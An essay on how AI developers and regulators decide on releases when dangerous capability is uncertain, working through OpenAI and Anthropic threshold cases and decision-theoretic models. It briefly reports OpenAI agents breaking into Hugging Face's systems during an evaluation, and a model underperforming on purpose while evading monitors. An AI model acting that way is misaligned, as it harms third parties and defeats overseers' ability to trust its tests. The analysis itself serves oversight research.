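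GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, after its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. But the two models scored similarly on two of the tests. They did equally well on a set of professional hacking puzzles. On a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

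This procedure is cautious about models that pass but less so about models that fail, since OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes evaluation results as a lower bound on capability. In biology, OpenAI guards against one cause of low scores by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This can matter a lot, because GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one biology test.

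OpenAI added monitoring and reserved some advanced uses for vetted customers. According to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI sends suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. It also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. This delayed a source of revenue. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called the model the first that "hits" High in cybersecurity, a more definite claim than the system card makes.

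### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if, without human guidance along the way, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

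OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended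 operating system. These exploits are strong evidence of ability, but they cover only a few systems, so OpenAI had to use some judgment in deciding that Astra could do the same in "many".

OpenAI released the model on 3 September with additional safeguards, including a monitor on all tool use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor uses a significant amount of computing power. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

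By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was also on hold and did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The threshold was not the only reason for these delays and costs. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an incident in July, when its agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcements do not separate the effects of the precautionary finding from those of the response to the break-in.

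The finding of 7 August also had weaker consequences than a strict reading of the framework might suggest. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let work continue if it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that the halt applied only to a model it had found to be Critical, or that the new requirements were the safeguards it had to specify. In the earlier cases, a model that might have crossed a threshold received the safeguards meant for one that had, but OpenAI applied precautions more selectively to Astra, where the prescribed response was much more burdensome.

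### Why one choice does not reveal the rule

The developers acted on a bad case they could not exclude, so their decisions look like applications of the maxmin rule. A developer maximising expected utility might also have chosen the same safeguards, because the possible loss is so large.

Suppose that safeguards cost k whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, and that they prevent all the harm. If the developer releases the model without them, it loses nothing when the model is below the threshold and an average of L when it is above. With a single probability p that the model has crossed, expected utility favours safeguards when

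pL > k.

Under maxmin, the highest probability in the developer's range takes the place of p. If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.40, as in the earlier example, the rules recommend safeguards at different values of L:

| Rule | Adds safeguards when L is more than |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | 2.5 times k |
| Minimax regret | 4.4 times k |
| Expected utility, with p = 0.2 | 5 times k |
| Expected utility, with p = 0.05 | 20 times k |

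If L is more than 20 times k, every rule in the table recommends safeguards, so a developer's choice to use them doesn't show which rule it followed. L could easily be that large for the harms these policies address. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $1 billion and that a model above the threshold would have a 15% chance of causing $200 billion in damage without them. Then L is $30 billion, or 30 times k.

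A developer's own gains and losses are also hard to observe. Anthropic expected to learn from using its safeguards early, which offsets some of their burden. A High classification may even help sales, since customers can take it as a sign that a model is powerful. And a developer may not bear the full loss if its model causes a disaster, so the L that affects its decision may be much smaller than the harm to society.

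We would learn more from cases in which safeguards are burdensome relative to the possible loss, because the rules then lead to different decisions. OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is closer to such a case, but it doesn't show which rule OpenAI followed either. Maxmin allows a developer to forgo safeguards that are too burdensome, and a developer following any of these rules could stop the riskiest work and continue the rest. It would help to know how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra had crossed the threshold, but its August and September announcements give no probability.

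Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

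With Opus 4, Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed because of similar doubts. Its decision not to do so this time would, by itself, suggest that it had become less cautious. But it still did much of what crossing would have required, which suggests a smaller change. A written report also requires few resources compared with the security measures of ASL-3, so almost any decision rule could lead to one.

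### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls on the side arguing for release, and its weight depends on how strong the evidence must be before the developer considers a dangerous capability ruled out. In all these cases the developer set that standard itself. OpenAI chose the three cyber tests and their pass marks, and Anthropic decided that its subjective assessments of Opus 4.6 were good enough. A developer under commercial pressure could keep the burden of proof on the same side but accept weaker evidence. Outsiders would find this hard to notice because the published wording would stay the same.

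Company policies offer limited protection against this. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework does not commit OpenAI to any particular safety practice. The framework contains firm language about safeguards, but it lets the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI did add safeguards in each case described here, so the criticism applies more to what the policy guarantees than to how the company has behaved. OpenAI can also decide to change the policy. On 18 August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release, which may well make the framework stricter.

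Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves value judgments, including how to treat uncertainty. On that view, the standard of proof is partly a political question, and a developer's technical expertise does not entitle it to make the final decision.

Outside testing does not automatically shift the burden of proof to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check both a company's safety claims and its decision-making. It distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, so the company gets the benefit of the doubt on whatever they cannot check. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues regard the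 first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the top two are feasible yet.

Developers can also influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published, for example through a non-disclosure agreement like METR's with OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, and want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Even an auditor with full access could be misled by a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the monitors detecting it, in tests designed to make it evade monitoring. If later models share this ability, a low score will be weaker grounds for ruling out a capability.

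The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its computing threshold poses systemic risk, unless the developer convinces the European Commission otherwise. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which includes demanding information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The presumption determines which developers have additional duties, but each developer still makes the first judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in its own policy.

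## A release decision when the risk is known only as a range

In the precautionary decisions of 2025 and 2026, the possible loss was so much larger than the burden of safeguards that almost any decision rule could have led to the same decisions. When the two are closer in size, different rules can lead to different decisions. A small numerical game shows how the rules differ and how a developer that knows the evaluator's rule would respond.

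No published model appears to cover this exact situation. The nearest is *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses credal sets to determine which regulations are feasible when companies know more than the regulator. Outside AI, *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) offers a framework for settings such as pricing, auctions and voting, in which a designer of rules has probabilities for only part of another party's private information and applies maxmin to the rest. The game below uses invented payoffs and the standard definitions of the decision rules. It illustrates the logic of those rules and does not predict what any real evaluator will do.

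### One range, four rules

An evaluator can allow unrestricted release or require safeguards. Its payoff depends on whether the model is above the capability threshold.

| Evaluator's choice | Model below the threshold | Model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 10 | −90 |
| Safeguards | 4 | 4 |

Safeguards cost the evaluator 6 when the model is harmless, because they block legitimate uses. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the expected payoff of unrestricted release is

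10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p.

This is at least 4 when p is at most 0.06, so an evaluator with a single value for p only needs to check whether it exceeds 0.06.

Now suppose the tests show only that p is between 0.01 and 0.09. The expected payoff of release then ranges from 9 to 1, and the rules lead to different decisions.

| Rule | Score of release | Score of safeguards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
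| Maxmin | 1 | 4 | Safeguards |
| Expected utility at the midpoint, 0.05 | 5 | 4 | Release |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 3 | 5 | Release |
| Alpha-maxmin | 9 − 8α | 4 | Release if α is at most 0.625 |

The regret scores come from the two ends of the range. If p is 0.09, release yields 1 and safeguards would have yielded 4, a shortfall of 3. If p is 0.01, safeguards yield 4 and release would have yielded 9, a shortfall of 5.

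An evaluator who computes regret separately for each state reaches the opposite conclusion. Releasing a model above the threshold has a regret of 94, and putting safeguards on a model below it has a regret of 6. The largest average regret is 94 × 0.09 = 8.46 for release and 6 × 0.99 = 5.94 for safeguards, so the evaluator requires safeguards. This version compares the evaluator with somebody who knows whether the model has crossed the threshold, while the version in the table compares it with somebody who knows only the correct p. If an evaluator announces that it uses minimax regret, developers can't tell which decision to expect unless it also specifies the version.

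### Who gains from a vague result

Let the range have centre c and half-width w, so that it runs from c − w to c + w. The alpha-maxmin score of release is

α[10 − 100(c + w)] + (1 − α)[10 − 100(c − w)] = 10 − 100[c + (2α − 1)w].

The evaluator therefore allows release when

c + (2α − 1)w ≤ 0.06.

In effect, the evaluator acts on a single probability, c + (2α − 1)w. When α is above one half, a wider range raises this probability and makes release less likely. When α is below one half, a wider range lowers it. At one half, the width has no effect, and the evaluator makes the same choices as under the table's version of minimax regret.

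The parameter α also describes who bears the burden of proof. It doesn't affect the decision when the whole range lies on one side of 0.06, because every rule then gives the same answer. With a half-width of 0.04, it can matter only for centres between 0.02 and 0.10. For those models the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is above 0.06, and the uncertainty counts against the developer if α is above one half.

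Current policy leans towards placing the burden of proof on developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough to release. Developers of general-purpose AI who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. So a developer whose model is far below any threshold can use cheaper, less advanced tests, while one with a borderline model needs better ones.

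To see how α affects testing, suppose that unrestricted release is worth 5 more to the developer than release with safeguards. The developer can lower w by paying for better tests. It can also lower c by building in a safety margin, for instance by removing hazardous material from the training data to make the model less likely to exceed the threshold. Assume for now that better tests narrow the range without moving its centre, and that each 0.01 reduction in c or w costs the developer either 1 or 2. The table starts from a half-width of 0.04.

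| α | Centre c | Probability the evaluator acts on | Reduction needed | Developer's net gain at a cost of 1 | Net gain at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maxmin) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 (maxmin) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
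| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | none | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 | none | 5 | 5 |

If the net gain is negative, the developer accepts safeguards and spends nothing. A maxmin evaluator thus leads the developer with c = 0.05 to spend 3 on improvement at the lower cost and nothing if that cost doubles. The developer with c = 0.07 merely breaks even at the lower cost. It also can't qualify through testing alone, because a perfect test that left the centre unchanged would give 0.07, which is too high.

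Better tests and safety margins are equally useful to the developer only under maxmin. When α is 0.75, taking 0.01 off the half-width lowers the evaluator's probability by only 0.005, so the developer prefers a safety margin unless testing costs half as much. When α is 0.25, the developer with c = 0.07 obtains release only because its evidence is vague. It would lose 5 if a perfect test confirmed 0.07, so it has good reason to avoid such a test.

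Real tests can also move the centre of the range, and the developer may not know in which direction. Suppose it thinks a perfect test is equally likely to return any value from 0.01 to 0.09, so the chance of a value no higher than 0.06 is 5/8. Under maxmin, the developer currently faces safeguards and has nothing to lose, so the test is worth 5/8 × 5 = 3.125 to it. If α is one half, the developer already has permission to release and has a 3/8 chance of losing it through the test, for an expected loss of 1.875. An evaluator who shares the developer's expectations and would otherwise allow release gains about 0.56 from the test, but would have to require it or pay for it.

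A developer that would get permission to release its model without a test has little to gain from further evidence under any rule. When the burden of proof is on developers, more of them would be refused permission without further evidence, so more are willing to pay for a good test.

### Safety margins and an unknown cut-off

An evaluator can also build in a safety margin by requiring a result better than 0.06. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins large enough to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the measures taken against it. It notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range and give no clear line. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, by contrast, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds on the understanding that it "should be possible to assess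 whether thresholds have been breached".

How the evaluator sets the margin affects developers' incentive to improve their tests. Suppose the evaluator adds a fixed 0.04 to the centre of every range. For a range with a half-width of 0.04, this is the same as maxmin. But the developer gains nothing from narrowing the range, since the margin stays at 0.04 however good the tests are. A margin equal to the half-width is just as strict at the start, but it shrinks as the range narrows, so the developer benefits from better tests.

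A stricter cut-off can also give the evaluator a share of the benefit from the developer's effort. Under maxmin with a cut-off of 0.06, the developer with c = 0.05 lowers the upper end of its range to exactly 0.06. Release then has a worst expected payoff of 4, no better than safeguards. If the evaluator could commit to a cut-off of 0.045, the developer would spend 4.5, still less than the 5 it gains, and the evaluator's worst expected payoff would rise to 5.5. Without that commitment, the developer stops at 0.06 because it knows the evaluator would accept it.

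The developer often does not know the cut-off. A regulator may interpret words such as "significantly assist" in company policies differently from the company. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) models players who lack even probabilities for one another's preferences. Suppose the developer in the release game knows only that the cut-off for the upper end of its risk range lies between 0.04 and 0.08.

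A developer that applies maxmin to its own decision prepares for 0.04. It either reaches 0.04 or does nothing, because reaching only 0.05 costs money and in the worst case still isn't enough. The table shows the highest upper end from which it is still willing to try, including cases where it only breaks even.

| Cost per 0.01 | Cut-off known to be 0.06 | Cut-off between 0.04 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
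| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.065 |

If each 0.01 reduction costs 1, a developer starting from 0.10 would spend 4 to meet a known cut-off of 0.06 but gives up if the cut-off might be 0.04. A developer starting from 0.085 spends 4.5 to be sure of meeting the unclear cut-off, instead of the 2.5 it would spend to meet the known one. An unclear cut-off therefore leads cautious developers that are already close to make more effort, but leads some others to make none when they would have improved to meet a clear one.

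A less cautious developer that starts from 0.09 and is 90% sure that the cut-off is at least 0.06 can spend 3 to reach 0.06 for an expected benefit of at least 4.5. A developer applying maxmin in the same position can at best break even. To predict the effect of keeping its cut-off vague, an evaluator would need to know how developers deal with ambiguity.

### Equilibrium when the players are averse to ambiguity

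When everyone knows the cut-off, the game has a simple equilibrium in which the developer with c = 0.05 lowers the upper end of its range to 0.06 at a cost of 3, and the maxmin evaluator allows release. In more complicated games, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the players' attitudes to ambiguity.

Azrieli and Teper (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, define an equilibrium that allows for many different decision rules. Given everyone's strategies, each player has an expected payoff in every possible state of the world, and the player's decision rule turns these payoffs into a single score. In equilibrium, no player can raise their score by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is called ex ante because players judge their strategies before receiving private information.

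Azrieli and Teper prove that, for decision rules that are continuous and favor higher payoffs, every finite game has such an equilibrium if and only if all players are averse to uncertainty. Uncertainty aversion means that mixing two equally good options never makes a player worse off. It is one of the conditions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, so maxmin satisfies it.

The working-paper version, Azrieli and Teper (2009), gives an example in which no equilibrium exists. Two players each choose between two actions without knowing which of two states holds. One player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Players who maximise expected utility would each toss a coin. But here both players are optimists who judge a strategy only by its payoff in the better state. Tossing a coin lowers that payoff, so neither will do it. Whichever pair of actions they choose instead,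 one of them wants to switch.

The release game has only two states, above and below the threshold, so an alpha-maxmin evaluator meets the condition whenever α is at least one half. If the developer is also averse to uncertainty, an equilibrium must exist. When α is below one half, an equilibrium may still exist but is not guaranteed. An evaluator who distinguishes three states, such as below High, High and Critical, can fail the condition for any α less than 1. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Players' Ambiguities on External Factors* (2015) finds equilibria among ambiguity-seeking players in games where more effort by one player encourages the others to make more effort.

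Ex ante equilibrium permits empty threats because it does not test what a player would do in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. In *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020) also require sequential optimality, which means that each player's strategy must be the best at every point where they might have to act, given the others' strategies and the player's beliefs at that point. They assume that players follow the smooth ambiguity rule, and prove that such equilibria exist in every finite game of the kind they study.

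Their main example shows that a player can gain by being hard to predict. A large country wants two small ones to make peace. If both cooperate, the one it favours receives 5 and the other receives 4. If the talks fail, it can punish one, leaving it with 0 and the other with 10, or stay neutral, which gives each 6. Failed talks therefore give the small countries a total of 10 or 12, compared with 9 for peace. If they are neutral towards ambiguity and share the same beliefs, no threat of punishment can persuade both to cooperate.

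The large country can do better by making its choice depend on something whose probability is ambiguous. If the small countries are averse enough to ambiguity, each gives extra weight to the chance that it will be punished, and both cooperate. The threat must still be credible. The large country receives a payoff of 1 for punishing whichever country broke off the talks. If it would receive more by staying neutral, the small countries foresee that it won't punish anyone, and the talks fail.

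By analogy, an evaluator might keep its cut-off ambiguous so that cautious developers prepare for the strictest one. But if a developer submits a model whose range ends at 0.05, a maxmin evaluator is guaranteed 5 from release and 4 from safeguards, so it would have no reason to carry out a threat to refuse. The ambiguity is more believable if it comes from something outside the evaluator's control. Hanany and colleagues mention that governments hold office only temporarily, and a regulator whose leadership changes could be unpredictable for the same reason.

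### Minimum standards when safety is exactly measurable

Developers may respond badly to a safety rule even when the evidence is precise. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) assume that the regulator can measure safety exactly and enforce a minimum, and find that a weak standard can still make products less safe.

Their model has two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and raises its safety from 0 to β₀. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁. Revenue increases with final safety, and the generalist receives a share δ of it. Each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. With all other coefficients set to 1, the profits are

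generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over δ before they invest. Fixing an equal split makes the mechanism easier to see.

| Minimum standard | Generalist's safety level β₀ | Final safety β₁ | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
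| 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever the generalist delivers, so every improvement by the generalist raises final safety and revenue. If a standard of 0.49 applies only to the specialist, the generalist can invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet it. The generalist then loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist stays in the market because it still makes a tiny profit. The final product is slightly less safe than it would have been without regulation.

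The fall in safety can be larger. In the equal-split case, any standard for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety to the level of the standard, so a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive some revenue, some standard below the unregulated safety level reduces safety. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

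Standards for both firms can avoid the problem and raise both firms' profits, as in the last row. Each firm bears the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue, so both invest too little. They would like to promise each other more investment, but the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. A legal standard makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever each firm receives only part of the revenue, suitable standards set slightly above the unregulated levels benefit both firms. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

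*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a related problem in which firms would collectively pay a provider to invest more in safety, but bargaining over fees does not produce the payment. It also assumes that audits work, so a regulator can enforce a safety minimum, raise the fines for accidents or subsidise safety work, though subsidies require public money.

Measurement error would change how strict these standards are in practice. To extend the example by Laufer and colleagues, suppose the regulator can measure safety only to within 0.05. If it requires the lower end of a product's range to meet the 0.49 standard, the specialist must aim for 0.54, which is safer than the unregulated 0.50. If it sets a standard of 0.54 but accepts any product whose upper end meets it, the specialist can aim for 0.49, and safety falls. The same written standard can therefore raise or lower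 safety, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

The backfiring result requires that revenue increase with safety. Buyers may pay little extra to reduce a danger that falls mostly on outsiders, such as someone misusing a model to make a weapon. Firms would then invest little in preventing it even without regulation, so a weak standard would displace little voluntary effort.

### Is maxmin too cautious?

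Maxmin gives developers the strongest incentive to narrow the range, but it can also lead them to pass up a valuable release. In the release game, a developer using maxmin chooses safeguards worth 4 over a release that would be worth 5 at the midpoint of the range and as much as 9 at the lower end. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, acknowledge that judging everything by the worst case may look "paranoid", as though nature chose the facts to harm the player.

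They reply that a worst-case player can use a smaller set. Their model shrinks the set towards a central value, according to a level of uncertainty between 0 and 1. A level of 0.25 narrows the range of 0.01 to 0.09 to 0.04 to 0.06, and maxmin then permits release. An alpha-maxmin evaluator who keeps the full range and has an α of 0.625 makes the same decision. Shrinking the set makes maxmin less extreme, but somebody still has to choose the level, which has the same effect as choosing α.

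Crespi and colleagues also measure the opportunity cost of uncertainty, which is the extra profit a player could obtain by reducing their own uncertainty while everyone else's actions stay the same. The maxmin evaluator's opportunity cost is 1 if p is really 0.05, but zero if p is above 0.06, because safeguards were the right choice in that case.

An evaluator who applies maxmin to decisions one at a time can do worse than one who considers them together, as in Elga's example of the two coin bets. Suppose each of ten models has a risk known only to lie between 0.01 and 0.09, and the evaluator has good evidence that the risks average 0.05. Releasing all ten has an expected payoff of 50 however the risk is divided among them, while applying maxmin to each model separately gives only 40. A maxmin evaluator can avoid this loss by judging the ten together, but this doesn't help with a single frontier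 model whose risk nothing else offsets.

Simulations also favour ordinary probabilities in some settings. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes players who observe tosses of a coin of unknown bias and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, for 1,000 rounds. A player who started with a single, flat probability distribution did at least as well as any other tested so far, and better than players with credal sets. Peden and colleagues note that the task does not cover all decision problems. It differs from a release decision in two important ways: the players can learn from many repetitions, and nobody else has an interest in what they observe.

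A separate objection is that the decision depends on how the evaluator chooses the set of probabilities. Maxmin uses only the upper end of the range, so one expert who insists on a probability of 0.5 could block a release that everyone else supports. Minimax regret has the same weakness in this game, because including 0.5 moves the midpoint of the range to 0.255. An expected-utility evaluator limits the effect of extreme estimates by averaging, but has to decide how much weight to give the expert. Under maxmin, a developer gains by getting the most pessimistic assumptions excluded, so it matters who has the authority to exclude them and whether they do so before seeing the results.

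Weighting a possibility is a compromise between including it and excluding it. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives each state a weight, which is its degree of membership in the set, and includes a residual state for possibilities that nobody has listed. Under its weighted version of minimax regret, precaution is right if the weighted regret of the risky action in the residual state exceeds the largest weighted regret of the safe action in the listed states. Suppose the only listed state in the release game is that the model is harmless, with a weight of 1, and that in the residual state unrestricted release has a payoff of −90 while safeguards still have a payoff of 4. The regret of safeguards in the harmless state is 6, and the regret of unrestricted release in the residual state is 94, so the evaluator should require safeguards if the residual state's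 weight is above 6/94, or about 0.064. The decision still depends on a weight that may be hard to justify.

Uncertainty about the quality of a test is a more serious problem for the claim that maxmin encourages testing. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, point out that if data might be completely uninformative, a maxmin decision-maker assumes that they are and ignores them. They use minimax regret instead, because it penalises ignoring data that could have been informative. In the release game, a worthless test would leave the upper end of the range at 0.09. If a maxmin evaluator cannot rule out that the test is worthless, even an excellent result will not lower the upper end, so the developer has no reason to pay for the test.

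The evaluator can restore the incentive by setting a minimum quality for the test, for example by checking that it detects the dangerous ability in models known to have it. The minimum need not be high. By Bayes' rule, a favourable result lowers the upper end of the range from 0.09 to 0.06 if it is about 1.55 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. But the evaluator must be confident that this ratio also holds for the developer's new model, even if the developer has prepared it for the test.

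## Approval by statistical test when the applicant knows more than the regulator

In the release game, the developer could choose only how much to spend on reducing the risk or improving its evidence. A company can also choose whether to apply for approval, and that choice depends on what it privately knows about its product. Statisticians and economists have studied how a regulator can make use of this dependence, mostly in drug approval. Their theorems apply to AI only by analogy, and some of their assumptions fit frontier developers poorly.

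### Why a 5% error rate does not keep bad products out

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, describe approval as a game with four steps:

1. The regulator announces a test.
2. A company that knows whether its product works decides whether to pay for a trial.
3. The trial produces evidence, and the regulator applies the test.
4. If the product passes, the company may sell it.

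The regulator knows neither the quality of a given product nor how common good products are. It starts from the null hypothesis that the product is worthless and rejects that hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong. The false-approval rate, τ, is the probability that a worthless product passes.

If a trial costs C and approval brings in R, a company with a worthless product expects a profit of τR − C. It stays away only if

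τ ≤ C/R.

A company applies for approval when it expects to gain, which is called the participation condition. If a trial costs 10, approval brings in revenue of 500, and the regulator approves 5% of worthless products, a company with a worthless product expects revenue of 25. That is more than the trial costs, so the company applies. To deter it, the regulator needs a false-approval rate of at most 10/500, or 2%.

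The share of approved products that are worthless depends on who applies as well as on the test's false-approval rate. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million, and worthless products pass 5% of the time and effective ones 80%. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with worthless products would lose $5 million on average, so they don't apply and every approved product works. If approval is worth $1 billion, they would gain $40 million on average, so they apply. With the same test and 20 worthless products for every effective one, 56% of approved products are then worthless.

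A fixed standard of 5% can also be too strict. When revenue is only five times the cost of the trial, a false-approval rate of 20% is low enough to deter applicants with worthless products. In the same paper's second example, where the trial is fairly weak, loosening the standard from 5% to 20% raises an effective product's chance of approval from 26% to 56%.

### Contracts that pay according to the evidence

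The regulator can also limit how much profit a company may earn, and let the limit depend on the results of the trial. Let f(Z) be the limit after evidence Z. A worthless product is then unprofitable if

E[f(Z)] ≤ C,

where E is the average over the results that a worthless product might produce. Dividing f by C gives a quantity that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians call this an e-value and interpret it as a bet. The company stakes the cost of the trial, at odds that would be no better than fair if its product were worthless.

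With a false-approval rate of 5% and a trial cost of 10, a profit limit of 200 satisfies the condition, because 0.05 × 200 = 10. The regulator can deter worthless products either by tightening the test to 2% or by keeping the 5% test and imposing this limit. A company whose product passes 80% of the time would still expect 160 under the limit.

Bates and colleagues prove that a set of contracts is best in the worst case if and only if every contract in it meets this condition. The worst case is taken over every possible mix of good and bad applicants, so this is the maxmin rule with a credal set that includes every mix. The regulator can't guarantee itself more than zero, because every applicant might be worthless, and then the best it can do is approve nobody. Contracts that meet the condition attract only products that work, so the regulator's payoff is never negative. If a contract breaks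 the condition, it attracts worthless products, and the expected payoff becomes negative as their share approaches 100%.

Refusing every product also guarantees zero, so this theorem alone does not identify a useful contract. Bates and colleagues show that if the public benefit of a working product rises in proportion to its profit, the regulator does best by allowing every contract under which a company would not profit from a worthless product. Companies can then propose their own terms, and the regulator only has to check that they meet this condition. In the simplest case, a company that could earn at most R proposes a pass-or-fail test with a false-approval rate of C/R. The regulator doesn't need to know R, because companies with larger markets choose stricter tests. But it needs the power to limit profits, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacks.

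*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive trials. In its model, a regulator decides how widely a company may market a treatment. An AI regulator could similarly limit a model to a small group of customers until the evidence improves.

### Would a placebo be profitable?

Bates and colleagues simplified the FDA's practice into three protocols to see whether American drug approval deters companies from submitting worthless products. They assumed that a company knowingly seeking approval for a placebo would choose cheap trials, costing $50 million in total. The last three columns show that company's expected profit, depending on how much approval would be worth to it.

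| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Requiring two successful trials deters companies from seeking approval for drugs they know don't work, except in the most lucrative markets. The FDA rarely uses the loosest protocol, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after only one of two trials had a statistically significant result.

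These figures describe a company's incentive to bluff, not how often companies do it. They assume that the company knows its drug is a placebo, and they leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers' reluctance to pay much for a doubtful drug.

### Applicants who are unsure or averse to risk

Companies often don't know whether their product works. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, give each company a private probability q that its product is worthless. If a working product passes with probability β, a company that is indifferent to risk applies when

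R[qτ + (1 − q)β] ≥ C.

Working products pass more often than worthless ones, so the left side falls as q rises. A company that applies therefore reveals that its q is below some limit. The regulator learns this without having to ask the company, which might not answer truthfully.

From this limit, Shi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the share of approved products that are worthless. If the regulator does not know β, the bound is

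τ(R − C) / ((1 − τ)C).

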